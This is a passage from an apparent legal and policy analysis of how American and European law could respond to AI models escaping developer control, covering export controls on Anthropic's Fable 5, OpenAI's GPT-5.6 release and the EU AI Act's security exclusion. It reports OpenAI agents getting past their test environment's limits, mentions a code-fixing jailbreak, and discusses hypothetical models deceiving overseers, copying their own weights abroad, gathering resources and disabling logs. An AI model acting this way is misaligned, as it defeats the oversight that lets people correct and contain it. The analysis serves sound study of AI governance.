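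Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies put government orders first when this is necessary for national defence. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. These powers are better suited to obtaining an AI model than to switching one off. In February 2026 the Defense Department reportedly threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's limits on military use.

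The Act also lets the government demand information from industries that matter to defence. President Biden used this power in the White House's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required developers of the most capable models to report on their training, security and safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. This security measure came close to covering the concealment case, and it applied even if nobody had been hurt. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

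### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's own order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about hacking. It directs officials to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

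The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

The order does not mention models that act outside their developers' control. Its test of hacking ability might still identify some of the models most likely to escape, since breaking out of a sandbox takes some of the same skills as breaking into a company's systems. But it would not show whether a model deceives its overseers or tries to gather resources.

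The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which concerns how a model behaves, to AI security, which concerns threats such as cyberattacks. It also discusses a presidential memorandum of 5 June that requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable". The administration therefore recognised the problem of control in the systems it planned to use, but did not include it in the review of private companies' models.

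### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported soon after midnight that the models were offline.

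Lutnick did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

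Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not give details.

Loss of control was not among the reasons on either account. A jailbroken model does what its user wants, against its developer's wishes. The legal grounds in the letter concerned technology that could help a foreign military. No official publicly suggested that Fable or Mythos had acted without instructions.

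On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The department dropped the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's legal argument was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was the first time the department had applied export controls to a model as such, as distinct from its source code or weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would extend export law to remote access, which suggests that current law does not cover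 it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that customers send a question and get an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department could reply that access eventually gives away some of the technology, because a rival can collect a huge number of answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has complained of this. But the department has the weaker argument under the existing export rules, because giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not an export, even though an engineer may be able to work out some of the source code from it.

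The letter was also broader than the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries. Its ban applied equally to, for example, a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer.

The department's procedure is also open to question. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation process. Kessler later testified that the kind of letter the department sent needs no review by other departments. This is a fair answer for the military intelligence rule, but it is less convincing for section 4817, whose temporary controls apply to technologies that the departments have already identified together.

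Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so a court might well decide that there was nothing left to rule on. Export decisions are also largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts usually review federal agencies. A claimant can still argue that officials violated the constitution or went beyond the export statute, but not simply that their evidence was poor.

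### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to the consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

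This procedure had little to do with control inside the company. While officials were deciding which customers could have GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was losing control of some of its own runs. On 26 June and again on 8 July, its agents, some of them running on that model, got past the limits of their test environment. Neither the export rules nor the executive order required OpenAI to tell the officials about this.

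In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether participating developers could share their models with other governments. Conner made the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the treatment of Anthropic made it risky for any developer to refuse a request.

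That argument has support on both sides of American politics. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its release.

The administration says the framework remains voluntary. Kessler expects the government to develop more rules on releasing the most capable models, but he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A voluntary scheme is hard to reconcile with his answer when asked how officials could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

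Conner's label seems to fit how models are released, but the system lacks most of the features that make licensing useful against loss of control. Its conditions are secret, and they seem to concern who receives a model rather than how its developer contains it.

### Speed, secrecy and political aims

The main advantage of the June order was speed. Two models were offline within about seven hours, whereas California took four months to sue over the July intrusion. That speed could matter a great deal if a model were helping someone attack hospitals.

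The order also had worldwide reach, but only because Anthropic controlled access to the models. It could not have recalled a copy running on someone else's machine. Khawam (2026) makes the same point about published weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, but thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

A ban on foreigners can make loss of control harder to detect. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the letter made no exception for foreign safety testers. It also shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom presumably study how the models behave.

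Secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials judged the danger well. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approval system was "almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff. One good reason to keep a test secret is that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But the government could still publish its procedure, and its reasons for an order once the danger had passed.

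Some critics suspect a political motive. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over the military use of its models, and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened officials and suggests they wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later and the fairly quick end of the controls count against that theory. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate, but worries more about other uses of the same power, such as giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other.

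An official could lawfully restrict a model partly for commercial reasons, because the export statute's policy, set out in the U.S. Code, includes maintaining American leadership in technology and strengthening the country's industry. In this instance the controls hurt an American exporter, and RANE warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, would add mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate. Such a statute could keep most of the speed if it let officials act first and required them to defend the order before a judge within days. It would also need to name loss of control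 as a reason for acting, or officials might continue to look only for dangerous users.

### The copying case under American export law

Export law could apply to the copying case if the rented server were abroad. Weights are much more clearly technology than a chatbot's answers, so a model that moved its own weights from Virginia to Frankfurt might have made an unlicensed export. The statute also forbids a company to "cause" or "permit" a prohibited export, so it would be harder for the developer to blame the model.

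The Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models. Without that rule, export controls would probably apply to an AI system copying itself to a server abroad only if officials had already sent the developer a letter imposing them. Copying to a server within the United States would usually not count as an export, although the copy would be just as dangerous.

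Export law is even less useful in the other two cases. In the concealment case nothing has to leave the country, and in the accumulation case a model could trade only with Americans. The security power best suited to both is probably the power to demand information from developers, which Biden used.

### The national security exclusion in the European Union

The European Commission has no equivalent of the power Lutnick used. The EU can act only where its members have given it authority, and under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments kept this responsibility because it concerns the survival of the state and depends on secrets they hesitate to share. Their defence policies also differ widely. For example, Austria is neutral and France has nuclear weapons.

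The AI Act follows the treaty by excluding, in Article 2(3), AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a private contractor can benefit from it as well as an army. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. It also covers a system sold for both civilian and military purposes.

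The exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models they are built on. A developer that sells a model to the public therefore still has duties on systemic risk, even if an army is among its customers. A model made solely for a defence ministry would probably never reach the market, so the Act would not require anyone to test whether it might disable its own logs, or to tell the AI Office if it did.

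The exemption for military AI leaves a serious gap, because military systems may have access to weapons, classified networks and large amounts of computing power. National rules may fill the gap, but the public cannot easily check them. The Council of Europe's AI treaty has a similar exemption. The European Convention on Human Rights does not, so a person who learned that a military AI system had endangered them could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

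A government cannot exempt everything it does from EU law by citing national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when governments made telephone and internet companies keep customers' data for security reasons. EU law would probably also apply if a government ordered hosting companies to search their customers' machines for an escaped model.

### What European governments can do themselves

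National authorities in the EU issue export licences under a common 2021 regulation. It lets a government restrict exports of unlisted items that have both civilian and military uses, to protect public security or human rights. It also covers software and technology sent electronically, so a government could use it to stop a developer from sending dangerous model weights abroad. Like US export controls, it does little to restrict a copy that stays in the country.

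Ordinary police law may be more useful. In Germany the authorities can take necessary measures to avert a concrete danger to public security, meaning a situation that is likely enough to cause harm if nobody intervenes. The more serious the harm, the less likely it has to be, much as the Constitutional Court held for nuclear reactors. The authorities can issue an order to whoever controls the source of the danger, even if that person has done nothing wrong.

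In the copying case, this could let officials make a hosting company switch off the server even though the company had rented it out in good faith. The company could challenge the order in court, where officials would have to explain what they thought the copy was likely to do. They would have a reasonable argument if the model was highly capable and someone had told them the copy was there.
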